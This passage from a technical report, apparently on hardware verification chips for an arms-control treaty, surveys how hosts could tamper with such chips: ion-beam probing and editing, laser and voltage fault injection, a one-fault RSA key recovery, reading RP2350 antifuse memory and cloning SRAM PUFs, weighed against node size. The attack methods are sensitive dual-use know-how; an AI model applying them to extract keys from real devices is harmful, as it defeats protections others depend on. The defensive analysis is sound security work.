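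Designers can also split each secret bit into several random-looking parts that reveal it only in combination. If there are *t* + 1 parts, an attacker has to read *t* + 1 wires within the same clock cycle to learn one bit. The extra circuitry grows roughly with the square of *t*. Even with two parts, one AND gate becomes four AND gates and four XOR gates. This defence relies on attackers having few probes, but an ion beam can make additional contact points. Splitting works the same way at any node, though the extra gates take up more silicon when the transistors are larger.

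### Burying the wires

Placing the shield below the top of the chip avoids the coarsest wiring. Wang, Shi and colleagues did this in *A Physical Design Flow against Front-side Probing Attacks by Internal Shielding*, using the chip's own working wires as the shield. Their design software puts most of the wires that carry secrets on the fourth metal layer or lower and runs ordinary signals over them on the sixth. A small added circuit compares each covering signal with a copy on a lower layer.

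They applied the method to AES and DES encryption circuits in a 32 nm library and measured the exposed area, which is the part of the sensitive wires that an attacker can drill to without completely severing a wire above.

| | AES | DES |
|---|---|---|
| Less exposed area, aspect ratio of 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Less exposed area, best beam considered | 78% | 55% |
| Extra chip area | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| Extra power | 5.9% | 15.2% |
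| Extra wiring | 16.9% | 39.6% |

Burying the wires clearly protects them better than a conventional shield on the top layer, which reduced the exposed area by less than 18 per cent. Burying them reduced it by 90 per cent for at most 5 per cent more chip area, but that result applies to a beam far worse than a state would use. Against the best beam, 20 per cent of the sensitive wires in the AES circuit and 30 per cent in the DES circuit still had some exposed area, and one accessible spot on a wire may be enough for an attack. Wang and colleagues analysed only layouts, and did not manufacture the circuits or try to probe them.

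The method covers only drilling from the front. In *iPROBE V2*, Gao, Wang and colleagues extended it to the back by putting one shield on the second metal layer and another on the eighth, with the sensitive wires in between. They report that this reduced the exposed area by nearly 80 per cent from both sides, with less than 2 per cent more chip area and 7 per cent more power. They would have preferred to put the upper shield on the sixth layer, where it would have protected the front better, but that left too little room for the wiring.

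Layouts like these need a chip with many layers. *Overview of Skywater Technology 130nm Process* describes an openly published process with one layer for local connections and five metal layers above it. Designers using it could still run ordinary wires over the sensitive ones, but they could not put a shield on an eighth layer. Having fewer layers also leaves less depth between the shield and the wires it covers, so an attacker can use a narrower hole. Shi and colleagues similarly say that cheap security chips often have neither the budget nor the layers for a full shield.

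### Editing at advanced nodes

Chipmakers developed most of these techniques to repair their own products. *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit*, a 2011 account of the technique at Intel by Livengood, Tan and colleagues, describes the first public demonstration of the company's 486 processor in April 1989. Intel's engineers had rewired every chip on the stage with an ion beam, and none would have worked otherwise. This matters for a treaty because it shows that a chip can work after being rewired.

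As features shrank, the openings that Intel's engineers could make narrowed from 1.2 µm for the 130 nm generation in 2002 to 350 nm for the 65 nm generation and 120 nm for the 32 nm generation in 2010. The width fell by a factor of ten over that period, while the number in the node's name fell by a factor of four. Livengood and colleagues expected the width to be below 60 nm by the 14 nm generation.

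They nevertheless describe work at 32 nm and 22 nm as very difficult. They write that reaching a transistor's signals from the front is "virtually impossible" with ten or more metal layers. Reaching them from the back is nearly as hard, because the wires and transistors are only about 100 nm apart. The beam has to make openings less than 100 nm wide and stop within 20 nm of the right depth.

Stopping at the right depth gets harder faster than the features shrink. The operator watches an image that the beam produces as it digs, and a clear image needs a certain number of ions for each point. *Focused Ion Beam Technology Challenges for Circuit Edit* (Greenzweig, Drezner and Raveh, 2016) explains that when every dimension shrinks to 0.7 times its previous size, each point in the image covers only about half the area (0.7² ≈ 0.49), so the same number of ions digs about twice as deep. The metal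 layer is also only 0.7 times as thick, so the share of its thickness lost while obtaining one clear image roughly triples with each generation (1/0.7³ ≈ 2.9). Greenzweig and colleagues, who also worked at Intel, thought the problem had reached the limit of feasibility by 2016, though they hoped new ion sources and better detectors would help.

Four years later, EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) claims successful edits on customers' 7 nm chips, while acknowledging that many experts think editing is no longer feasible below 20 nm. The document advertises EAG's editing service and gives no success rate. EAG also says that its smallest hole, 0.1 µm across and 20 times as deep, cannot reach the target directly in most 20 nm and 28 nm designs. Its operators therefore need special techniques, and success depends on their experience and on finding a place with enough clearance.

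The host might find the work harder than EAG does. EAG's customers want the edit to succeed and supply the complete layout, which its operators use as a map. The host would have to edit a chip designed to prevent edits, and might first have to reconstruct the layout from spare chips if it wasn't public. EAG says it can repeat a proven edit on hundreds of devices, which is closer to what a host with many modules would need than a single laboratory success.

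### Coming in from the back

An attacker who enters through the silicon at the back of the chip reaches the transistors and lowest wires first, without passing through the upper metal layers or a shield on top of them. Livengood and colleagues date the first ion-beam machine for editing chips from the back to 1996. EAG says this is often the better route on modern chips because they have so many metal layers. Wang and colleagues found no existing shield that adequately dealt with attacks from the back. Some of these attacks observe the transistors with light, without contact, but an attacker can also probe the chip electrically or edit it from this side.

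A large number of metal layers protects a buried wire much less when the attack comes through the back of the chip, and the spacing of the transistors and lowest wires matters more. A smaller node itself therefore helps the defender most against this route. By the rough figures given earlier, the finest wires on a 130 nm chip are over four times as far apart as on a 28 nm chip, which gives an operator far more room to work. Designers can respond by joining two chips back to back, so that neither has an exposed rear surface, or by adding a lower shield, as Gao and colleagues did.

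This route is also harder on the newest chips because their power wiring is on the back, where it covers the transistors. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* reports that Intel is already producing chips this way with its 18A process, and that Samsung and TSMC plan to follow. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells ion-beam equipment, says light from the back effectively cannot reach the transistors unless an ion beam first prepares the chip. In *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution*, the company says its system can open a window in such chips without compromising their performance. This is a sales claim, but chipmakers have a strong reason to want such a system to work, since they have to find faults in their own products.

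### A fixed design and improving instruments

Chipmakers' demand also makes a shield less effective over time. Manufacturers need to repair and test each new generation of chips, so instrument makers keep improving the beams, and anyone who buys or hires one gets the improvement. But in Wang and colleagues' words, "countermeasure designs do not change after they are put in place", and attackers have as long as they like to study them.

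In the earlier example, a hole 4 µm deep with an aspect ratio of 8 is 0.5 µm wide, too wide for the 0.22 µm gap. With the ratio of 20 that EAG reported in 2020, the hole would be 0.2 µm wide and would just fit, ignoring clearance and the difficulty of filling such a narrow hole. Similarly, Shi and colleagues' simulated shield went from covering almost every wire segment to covering none as the ratio rose from 5 to 9. In 2016 they gave 8.3 as the best ratio available for this kind of work.

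Shi and colleagues argue that delaying an attacker with unlimited resources can still defeat the attack, because passwords change and secrets lose their value. Delay protects a verification chip less well, because a host that extracts the device key after five years can forge every later record until the verifier stops accepting that key. Designers therefore have to plan for the instruments that will exist at the end of the chip's service, although at a mature node most of them already exist.

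### Node size, layer count and layout

Wang and colleagues' framework can separate the effect of the node from that of the layout. Using design libraries for 90 nm and 32 nm, both with nine metal layers, they calculated the highest aspect ratio that a one-layer shield could withstand in different positions. The figures below are for a target wire on the lowest layer and an attacker who must avoid the shield wires.

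| Position of the shield | 90 nm | 32 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 9 (top) | 2.07 | 3.26 |
| Layer 8 | 1.88 | 4.47 |
| Layer 6 | 5.63 | 9.04 |
| Layer 4 | 16.88 | 13.24 |

With the shield on the top layer, going from 90 nm to 32 nm raises the aspect ratio an attacker needs by a factor of about 1.6. Keeping the 90 nm process and moving the shield down to layer 6 raises it by a factor of about 2.7. A 90 nm chip with its shield on layer 6 is therefore harder to drill into than a 32 nm chip with its shield on the top layer. Even with both shields on layer 4, the 90 nm chip is harder to drill into, probably because thicker insulation between its layers forces the attacker to dig deeper. Wang and colleagues warn that two processes with the same feature size can differ widely for this reason.

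Designers cannot simply choose the best row, because a shield on layer 4 leaves only three layers for the sensitive wires and obstructs connections to the layers above. The values also depend on how sensitive the alarm is. If it responds only to a complete break, the best one-layer shield in the 32 nm library has a ratio of only 4.1 in Wang and colleagues' other study, well within the reach of existing beams. All these values are calculated for drilling straight down from the front, and no comparable experiment on real chips tests the same circuit at two nodes.

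For probing from the front, the position of the shield and the depth of the sensitive wires matter at least as much as the node. Intel's engineers also said the number of metal layers made it hard to get in from the front. They said the close spacing of wires and transistors made it hard to get in from the back, where smaller features also directly make it harder to stop at the right depth. The premise that larger features make tampering easier is therefore well supported for editing and for attacks from the back, but much less so for front-side probing.

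The choice between 130 nm and 28 nm matters more for a treaty chip than the numbers suggest, because 28 nm offers both finer wires and more layers in which to bury the key. A careful layout at 130 nm can make up part of the difference on the front of the chip, but it cannot bring the transistors closer together. Going below 28 nm would make the host's work slower and more dependent on expert operators, but according to EAG, customers could already buy such work at 7 nm in 2020.

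## Disturbing and observing a chip while it runs

The host can also attack the verification chip without touching any wire inside it. It can disturb the chip so that it makes errors, which is called fault injection, or measure the chip's power use or the faint infrared light its transistors give off. These measurements can reveal secrets as the chip handles them. Wire spacing limits these attacks much less than it limits drilling. Smaller transistors make them easier in some ways and harder in others.

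### How small a spot of light can be

When silicon absorbs light, it frees electric charge. Transistors near the lit spot collect the charge as a brief current, which can upset a logic signal or change a stored bit, as *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) explains. In 2002 two Cambridge researchers caused such faults with a photographic flashgun mounted on a microscope. One of them recounts in *Tamper Resistance*, a textbook chapter from about 2020, that by 2007 smart cards, then made on 180 nm and 130 nm processes, had become hard to attack this way from the front. The main obstacle was the seven or so layers of metal above the transistors, more than the size of the features.

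Attackers now usually shine an infrared laser through the back of the chip. Silicon is largely transparent at wavelengths near 1.1 µm, but the silicon around the transistors still absorbs enough light to cause a fault.

No lens can focus light to a perfect point. The smallest distance it can resolve, which is also roughly the width of its smallest spot, is:

resolution = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

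The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens brings to a focus, and it can be larger when the light travels through a dense material instead of air. With the common 1,064 nm laser, an ordinary microscope lens with a numerical aperture of 0.7 gives a spot of about 760 nm. A silicon immersion lens, which sits directly on the back of the chip, can reach a numerical aperture of about 3, which gives a spot of about 180 nm.

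A static memory cell, which holds one bit of a chip's working data in six transistors, gives a sense of scale for these spots. As a rule of thumb, its area is about 150 times the square of the length in the node's name.

| | 130 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one memory cell | about 2.5 µm² | about 0.12 µm² |
| Width of the cell, if square | about 1.6 µm | about 0.34 µm |
| Area under a 760 nm spot | a fifth of a cell | four cells |
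| Area under a 180 nm spot | a hundredth of a cell | a fifth of a cell |

With an ordinary lens, an attacker can hit a single cell on the 130 nm chip but would light up about four at once on the 28 nm chip. The immersion lens almost exactly cancels this difference, because its spot covers the same share of a 28 nm cell as the ordinary lens's spot does of a 130 nm cell.

The smaller cell is also easier to upset. The charge that holds a bit is roughly the cell's capacitance multiplied by its supply voltage, and both fall as transistors shrink. A weaker pulse can therefore flip the bit, though it may flip neighbouring bits too.

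### Laser experiments from 350 nm to 28 nm

Experiments on real chips show that lasers can still cause precise faults as features shrink. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes a test on a 90 nm microcontroller, a small processor with its own memory. The researchers fired a 1,064 nm laser at the chip as it read a 32-bit word from memory. By moving the spot sideways, they could choose which bits the laser forced to 1.

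The survey *SoK* (2025) reports that researchers changed single bits or bytes on a 350 nm chip in 2010. Experiments in 2016 produced single-bit faults at 90 nm and, with some limitations, at 45 nm. *Tamper Resistance* reports that attackers have still been able to flip bits at 28 nm by using immersion lenses, even though the laser spot is about a micrometre wide. A spot of that size would cover six or seven memory cells by the rule of thumb above.

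A wide spot can still flip a single bit because the beam is brightest at its centre. At low energy, the cell nearest the centre may be the only one to collect enough charge to change. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* warns that too much energy disturbs several parts of the circuit at once, or causes a short circuit that leaves the chip unresponsive. The attacker therefore has less room for error on a smaller node.

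Timing can also be a problem. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) says attackers can control laser pulses to within nanoseconds, but *SAT-based Reverse Engineering of Gate-Level Schematics using Fault Injection and Probing* (2018) notes that the disturbance may last longer than one clock cycle. On a fast chip, a single pulse may then spoil several steps of a calculation instead of one.

Smaller nodes also require more preparation. According to *Tamper Resistance*, attackers have to thin the silicon to between 2 and 5 µm for nodes below 65 nm. The host could ruin the chip at this step too, but thinning is routine for a well-equipped laboratory. Because these experiments used different circuits and equipment, they show that laser faults are possible at each node, but not how much harder they are at smaller nodes. Larger features do make laser tampering easier, but only to a limited extent.

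Designers can make laser faults less useful to an attacker by choosing the bit patterns for a control circuit's states so that the faults a laser is likely to cause don't lead to a state the attacker wants. *TRANSPOSE* (2024) proposes such an encoding, which takes account of where the bits are on the chip. It also cites a 2018 paper that argues for FD-SOI, a process that puts a thin insulating layer beneath the transistors. The choice of process is partly independent of node size, since factories offer 28 nm processes both with and without this layer.

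### One faulty signature

The host may not need to control which bit it changes. RSA, a common method of signing, relies on a public number *N*, which is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. To save time, many chips calculate the signature separately for each prime and then combine the results. If a fault spoils only the *q* half, the result is a wrong signature *s* for the message *m*. Anyone can then recover one of the primes from public values:

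*p* = greatest common divisor of (*s*^*e* − *m*) and *N*

Here *e* is the public exponent used to check signatures. The formula works because the *p* half is still correct, so *s*^*e* − *m* is divisible by *p* but not by *q*. Once the attacker knows *p*, they can work out *q* and the whole signing key. *Tamper Resistance* notes that "one laser shot is all it takes". Almost any error in the *q* half will do, so the attacker doesn't need to hit a single chosen bit, and a chip with tiny transistors is as exposed to this attack as one with large transistors.

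The defence does not depend on transistor size either. The chip can check each signature with its own public key before releasing it, which takes much less computation than signing. A designer would also have to ensure that another fault could not make the chip skip this check.

### Voltage, timing and electromagnetic pulses

Voltage faults are not aimed at any one place on the chip. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* explains that a momentary drop or rise in the power supply can make a processor skip instructions or corrupt data. Between two ticks of the clock, signals have to pass through a chain of gates and settle. A drop in voltage slows the gates, and if a signal arrives late, the chip stores the wrong value. The chip's main protection is its slack:

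slack = time between clock ticks − time the slowest signal needs

At 150 MHz, the clock ticks every 6.7 nanoseconds. If the slowest signal needs 5 nanoseconds, a glitch has to make it take about a third longer to cause an error. At 75 MHz, the glitch would have to make it take almost three times as long. Smaller transistors switch faster, but designers usually use that to raise the clock speed, so the spare time in each cycle does not automatically grow. A verification chip at any node could instead run at a lower clock speed, if it could still keep up with the data it monitors. Capacitors and regulators inside the package can also smooth out a brief disturbance in the power supply before it reaches the gates.

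An attacker can cause an electromagnetic fault by holding a coil close to the chip and sending a sudden pulse through it, which induces brief voltages in the chip's wiring. The pulse acts on a region much larger than a memory cell at either 130 nm or 28 nm, so its effect depends mainly on the wiring layout, the operation running at that moment and the chip's error checks.

### A public challenge on a 40 nm chip

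In August 2024 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, released the RP2350, an openly documented microcontroller that costs about a dollar. It has several defences against faults, and it stores its keys and security settings in a memory whose bits can change from 0 to 1 but never back. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) identifies the RP2350's manufacturing process as TSMC's 40 nm, which makes it a mature-node chip.

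Days after the release, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from this memory. According to the company's *Security through transparency*, nobody had succeeded after a month, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Four entries then succeeded, and the company paid $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security firm the company had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

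| Attacker | Method | What went wrong | Repair in the A4 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Cutting power to the one-time memory | The chip read a false value and turned debugging back on | New circuitry around the memory |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch | The processor skipped an instruction and ran unapproved software | New start-up software |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser through the back | The chip checked the signature of the wrong data | New start-up software |
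| Hextree | Two electromagnetic faults | The chip failed to lock part of the one-time memory | New start-up software |
| IOActive | Imaging with an ion beam | Stored bits became visible | None |

The chip has glitch detectors that halt it when they sense a disturbance in its power supply. Hextree found that even at their most sensitive setting, the detectors missed enough glitches for attacks to remain feasible. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by the people behind the five attacks, describes how to break the chip despite such countermeasures. Their presentation gives two reasons why the detectors failed. The detectors were calibrated for a 150 MHz clock, but the start-up software that Muench attacked runs on a slower one. They also monitor only certain places on the chip, so an electromagnetic pulse can disturb another part without triggering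 them.

Courdesses used a laser for a similar reason. *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget*, which he published under the name courk (2025), describes how he built his own equipment and bypassed the chip's signature check with a single fault. According to IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures*, he adapted an OpenFlex microscope for this. Raspberry Pi later lowered its estimate of the cost of laser attacks.

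According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the company fixed the first four flaws in the table by changing only the metal wiring that connects the gates. It could change the start-up software this way because the software's bits are part of that wiring. The new chip kept the same transistors at the same 40 nm node, so these four attacks depended on design mistakes that a smaller node would not have corrected.

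Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes a successful attack on the repaired chip. Ledger Donjon is the security laboratory of Ledger, which makes devices that store cryptocurrency keys. The researchers set the glitch detectors to maximum sensitivity and permanently disabled debugging, as the original challenge required. They then used the light that transistors emit to find a register that could turn debugging back on. They changed the two bits they needed by firing laser pulses at two nearby positions, and then extracted the chip's secret. The equipment cost about $250,000.

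This attack is closer to what a treaty's host would need than many laboratory breaks, because the chip could still run afterwards. However, the researchers had cut open the back of the package and had to add a copper wire to restore an electrical connection. They had also prepared the target themselves, and it was a $1 microcontroller, which is much weaker than a purpose-built verification chip. The challenge shows that attackers can defeat an openly documented 40 nm chip that has several countermeasures. It doesn't show whether 40 nm made their work easier, because there was no matching contest on an advanced node.

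### What redundancy can and cannot stop

The Ledger attack also shows how an attacker can bypass redundancy. The RP2350 stores several copies of its permanent security settings and takes a vote among them, so changing one copy has no effect. The researchers avoided this protection by changing just two bits in the register that overrides the debugging ban.

A more thorough design would duplicate the circuits that make decisions as well as the stored settings. Two processor cores can run the same calculation in step and compare results, or three can run it and the chip can use the majority result. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus says in Semiconductor Engineering that an attacker then has to make the attack as redundant as the defence, and that this can be surprisingly hard.

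The protection gained by requiring two faults at once depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each fault succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the two are independent, both will succeed together once in a million attempts. A machine making ten attempts a second would still succeed, on average, in a little over a day. Hextree's double fault worked fairly reliably, and Raspberry Pi says the contest made it lower its estimate of how hard multiple faults are.

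A host with years of custody could easily make a million attempts. The chip therefore needs a count of failed attempts that survives a restart, and it must erase the device key when the count reaches a limit. The RP2350's detectors only halt the chip, so the attacker can try again. But if a few alarms were enough to erase the key, a faulty power supply could disable the chip, and a host could blame the power supply after a failed attack. The verifier would have to decide how many false alarms it could tolerate. Larger transistors make the duplicated circuits bigger, but the circuit that signs the records can be small enough that this matters little.

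### Reading a memory that was supposed to be unreadable

IOActive's attack did not use faults, and Raspberry Pi could not block it by changing the wiring. The RP2350 stores each one-time bit in an antifuse, a tiny insulating film that the chip permanently breaks down to record a 1. Manufacturers and outside researchers had described this kind of memory as extremely secure because the break is hard to see.

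As features shrank, stored bits became harder to see. Zonenberg and colleagues show a memory from the 1970s in which the break in each fuse is about 700 nm wide and visible under an ordinary microscope. Antifuses from a 250 nm process are visible in cross-section under an electron microscope. The insulating film in a modern antifuse can be as thin as 1 nm, so seeing the break directly requires a transmission electron microscope, which passes electrons through a very thin slice of the chip. A commercial laboratory quoted just over $3,000 per slice. Reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars.

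The IOActive team polished the chip down to its lowest metal layer and scanned the memory with an ion beam, which deposits electric charge. If a cell held a 1, the charge drained away through the broken film and the metal contact above the cell looked bright. Otherwise, the charge could not drain away and the contact looked dark. The contacts are much larger than the breaks in the film, so the team could read the bits without finding the breaks.

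Zonenberg and colleagues first spent about three days and used two test chips working out where each bit was. After that, preparing a chip took one day and reading a block of 4,096 bits took about an hour. The memory has 24 such blocks, so reading all of it would take about a day of instrument time. At the university rates they quote, $200 an hour for the machine and $165 for an operator, that would cost less than $9,000.

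The resulting copy was incomplete because two neighbouring cells share each contact, so a bright contact shows only that at least one of them holds a 1. If a key occupies one side and the other is empty, the attacker can read the whole key. Zonenberg and colleagues think this arrangement is likely in many products. They suggest storing the opposite bit in the neighbouring cell, which would make every contact look bright, though they expect further research to overcome this defence. Raspberry Pi recommends spreading each secret over a larger block of such pairs and recovering it with a hash, a calculation that scrambles its input.

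IOActive (2025) considers it highly likely that other products using the same family of 40 nm memory are vulnerable. Zonenberg and colleagues expect the physical effect to apply to other nodes, but they have tested only 40 nm. A smaller node could make the contacts harder to separate, but the 1 nm film gave less protection than its makers claimed.

The attack destroys the chip, so the host gets the stored key but no working module. A device key in permanent memory is vulnerable to this attack, however good the chip's fault detectors are. High-security products sometimes use battery-backed memory instead, which loses its contents when the chip senses an intrusion and cuts the power.

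### Power use as a source of secrets

A chip's power consumption changes with the data it processes. An attacker can record it many times and use statistics to find the key that best explains the variations. According to *Tamper Resistance*, every smart card on the market was vulnerable when the method became public in 1998. Electromagnetic emissions can give similar information.

Shrinking transistors weakens one part of this signal. The energy a gate uses to switch is roughly proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. If every dimension and the voltage shrank to 0.7 times their previous values, this energy would fall to about a third (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). With the same background noise, the attacker would need eight or nine times as many recordings, because the number needed grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio. In practice, voltage has fallen more slowly than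 transistor size, so the signal has weakened less than this.

Smaller transistors also tend to leak more current when idle, and the amount depends on the values the circuit holds. An attacker who can stop the clock can measure this steady current for a long time and average out the noise. A smaller node can therefore reduce the signal from switching while increasing the signal from leakage. Which chip reveals more about its key also depends on the design, the supply voltage and the host's control over the clock.

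Needing more recordings mainly delays the host. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025) says attacks on AES, a standard encryption method, can require hundreds of thousands or millions of recordings. If a verification chip used its device key once a minute, the host could collect about half a million recordings a year. A designer could make the delay matter by limiting how often the chip uses a key and replacing the key regularly. This would work only if the host could not trigger extra signatures, for example by restarting the chip repeatedly.

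Masking, like the defence against probing described earlier, splits secret values into random parts, so each recording reveals less. The RP2350's hardened AES software combines masking with a random order of operations. Raspberry Pi has offered $20,000 for a practical attack on this software since July 2025. After almost six months without a winner, the company removed the random ordering to make the contest easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026, according to its *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. In its own tests, Raspberry Pi could distinguish a key of all zeros from one of all ones, but could not significantly narrow down an ordinary key.

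This is encouraging evidence for masking on a 40 nm chip, but a prize of $20,000 may not attract the best attackers. Masking also protects only the calculation it covers. In its attack on the same chip, Ledger bypassed the encryption software and read the secret from memory.

### Are advanced nodes easier to attack?

Lee Harrison, an engineer at Siemens Digital Industries Software, told Semiconductor Engineering that "the more advanced nodes are always going to be easier to attack" because the technology itself is more vulnerable. This is the opposite of what the argument about transistor size assumes. The article was about how chips age, particularly in cars. As a chip wears out, its signals slow down and its timing slack shrinks, so a smaller disturbance can cause an error. The article says thin films and wires on advanced nodes are more susceptible to wear, which is partly why safety-critical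 car chips tend to use older nodes.

Harrison's reasoning is plausible for voltage faults and other disturbances that exploit narrow timing margins. It does not apply to drilling into a chip or editing it, where fine features make the work harder. The article also gives no measurements comparing attacks at different nodes, so "always" goes well beyond the evidence. Flashbots had made the opposite claim about probing, and both claims could be correct for the attacks they were meant to cover.

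The way memory loses its contents gives some support to Harrison's view. *Tamper Resistance* reports that data seems to persist longer after a loss of power as features shrink, though the time varies unpredictably even between chips of the same make. By the 1980s, engineers also knew that cold static memory could keep its contents longer without power, for several seconds below about −20 °C and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. A chip that protects its key by cutting power to the memory may therefore need to overwrite the key as well, and it needs a temperature sensor that responds before the host can freeze the chip.

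Ageing would matter more for a verification chip than for most products, because the host controls the temperature and power supply for years and could wear the chip out deliberately. A mature node gives the designer wider wires and thicker insulating films, which last longer. Sensors that track gradual wear can help distinguish normal ageing from a sudden disturbance, though the verifier would have to get their readings from the same chip that the host may be trying to wear out.

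## Copying the design and copying the identity

"Cloning" can mean copying a chip's design or copying its identity. Copying the design means making another chip that behaves the same way. Copying the identity means making a chip, or just a program, whose signatures the verifier accepts as those of one particular module. A host that has copied only the design can build any number of verification chips but can't sign a record that the verifier will accept.

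### A design that anyone may copy

In most industries the manufacturer wants to prevent both kinds of copying. In eeNews Europe's *Stepping up security in chip design*, the chief executive of Texplained, which breaks into chips and sells protection for them, says that serious counterfeiters want a chip's circuits and the software inside it. Her company's product is supposed to keep the software from leaking, so that even a perfect physical copy would be "dead silicon".

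If the parties publish the processor's design, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, and its software as well, a copy of a treaty chip from any competent factory will start up and record workloads just as the original does. It will lack only the device key. The parties want copies to work so that each of them can make the chip. Large features may make a secret design easier to reconstruct, but this design would be public.

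Flashbots accepts that keeping a design secret slows attackers down, and notes that Common Criteria, the standard used to evaluate almost all secure hardware, explicitly rewards designs that are not public. A host that has the published layout can also manufacture practice chips and ruin them while learning where to drill.

The parties also can't easily stop a host from making look-alikes. To keep states from subverting chips during production, Scher and Thiergart propose registering and inspecting the important factories, and using export controls on chipmaking equipment to reduce the number of countries to watch. That could work for leading-edge chips, which few factories can make. But a mature node is attractive because many factories can make chips at it, and a host that owns one can make chips from the published layout whenever it wants. The treaty therefore has to make look-alikes useless.

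### An unlicensed chip on a newer node

Companies that copy commercial products already face the same problem. Makers of consumer electronics often put a security chip in each accessory so that the main device will refuse unlicensed ones. For *Accessory Authentication* (2024), IOActive's laboratory took apart the security chips from a genuine accessory and an unlicensed clone that the main device also accepted.

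| | Genuine chip | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Node | 90 nm | probably 55 nm |
| Silicon area | 3.42 mm² | 1.36 mm² |
| Metal layers | 5 | 6 |
| Logic gates, at most | 475,000 | 450,000 |
| Flash memory | 1,520 kilobits | about 768 kilobits |
| Anti-tamper mesh | no | yes |

The two chips have almost nothing in common inside, so the copier did not reproduce the genuine design. The copier also did not reuse a chip from a discarded accessory, which is the cheaper way to make a small number of clones. IOActive concludes that somebody obtained the authentication key and loaded it into a different security chip. The clone has a better shield than the original, probably to stop other copiers from taking the key.

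The copy was also made on a newer node than the original. The original's feature size may affect how hard it is to extract the key, but once copiers have the key, they can put it in a chip of any size. This case does not show whether the original's 90 nm features made extraction easier, because IOActive inferred the theft from the finished product and did not learn how it was done. IOActive says copiers' tools range from $1,000 kits that work without opening the chip to silicon laboratories costing several million dollars.

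The original chip and the clone are hard to tell apart from outside because they have the same type of eight-contact package and similar markings, though the clone is thicker and its engraving is lighter. Once opened, they differ obviously in shape and colour. An inspector would have far fewer differences to find if the host manufactured the published layout at the original process node, which is easy to do when the node is mature.

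### What physically holds the key

Transistor size matters to a chip's identity mainly because of how the chip stores its key. A key that survives without power must leave a physical trace. *Inspection Resistant Memory* (2012) warns that if the key is valuable enough, a determined attacker can recover its bits from minute physical differences, using instruments that any major university rents out.

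Fuses leave the largest physical trace of the data they store. The chip records a bit by burning through a small strip of metal or polysilicon, and PUFsecurity's *PUFrt* includes an electron-microscope picture in which the burnt strips are easy to recognise from above. PUFsecurity has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells an alternative, but Flashbots also considers fuses hard to defend because blown ones are relatively large. Fuses are still common, and Apple uses them for the keys in its Secure Enclave.

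Programming an antifuse leaves only what Zajac (2009) calls microscopic damage to an insulating film, but on the RP2350 the larger contacts above the film revealed the stored bits.

Flash memory stores a bit as electric charge trapped inside a transistor. The charge is about 100,000 electrons in old chips and fewer than 1,000 in modern ones, according to *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy* (Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods, 2016). Removing a chip's layers in the usual way shows the transistor but not its charge, so designers had treated flash as a protection against reverse engineering. The researchers exposed the memory from the back and could then tell charged cells from uncharged ones by their brightness under an electron microscope. They estimated that, after half a day of preparation, the microscope could read all 32 kilobytes of a 350 nm microcontroller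 in about eight minutes.

Courbon and colleagues could also tell the bits apart on a 210 nm smart-card chip, though with less margin. The microscope's beam disturbs the charge, and on this chip they could combine fewer images before every cell looked the same. A third chip, at 350 nm but with one transistor per cell instead of two, showed only faint differences. Flash therefore seems harder to read when its cells are smaller, and the type of cell also seems to matter at the same node. They did not test anything as small as 130 nm, so their results don't cover the range that matters most to a treaty.

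The genuine accessory chip had a fourth kind of memory, mask ROM, in which the factory prints the bits as part of the wiring. IOActive read it and found the contents encrypted. Mask ROM can't store a key unique to each device, because every chip printed from the same masks holds the same bits.

### Keys that come from manufacturing differences

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, lets a chip produce its key without storing it. The most common type uses static memory cells (SRAM). Each cell contains two matched inverters that hold each other in opposite states, one at 0 and the other at 1. When the power comes on, tiny differences between their transistors decide whether the cell starts at 0 or 1. Most cells start at the same value every time, so a block of them gives a pattern that is almost constant for one chip but differs between chips. Error correction removes the remaining noise,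 and the chip turns the pattern into its key.

This suits an open design well. *Public-Key Based Authentication Architecture for IoT Devices Using PUF* (2020) points out that the differences do not appear in the layout, so someone with all the design files still can't work out the key. According to Flashbots, PUFs also rely on the claim that trying to read one disturbs its structure and permanently destroys the key.

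Researchers in Berlin tested that claim on SRAM PUFs in 2013, and it failed. To clone a PUF, an attacker has to characterise it, which means learning its response, and then reproduce that response elsewhere. Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013), in *Invasive PUF Analysis*, used a laser for the first step. Heating a transistor creates a small voltage, which changes the current through the chip by an amount that depends on the stored bit. By scanning the laser across the memory from the back of the chip, they read about 4,000 bits in one pass on a microcontroller they list at roughly 600 nm, and about 7,200 on another at roughly 300 nm. A later review, *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues), shows the same kind of laser-scan image from a 180 nm chip.

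Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) did both parts. *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) reports that they read an ATmega328P, the 600 nm device in the laser experiment, from the faint light its transistors emit. They then used a focused ion beam to trim or disconnect transistors in a second chip's memory cells, so that each cell would start up with the value they wanted. The edited chip gave the same response as the original, and its memory still worked.

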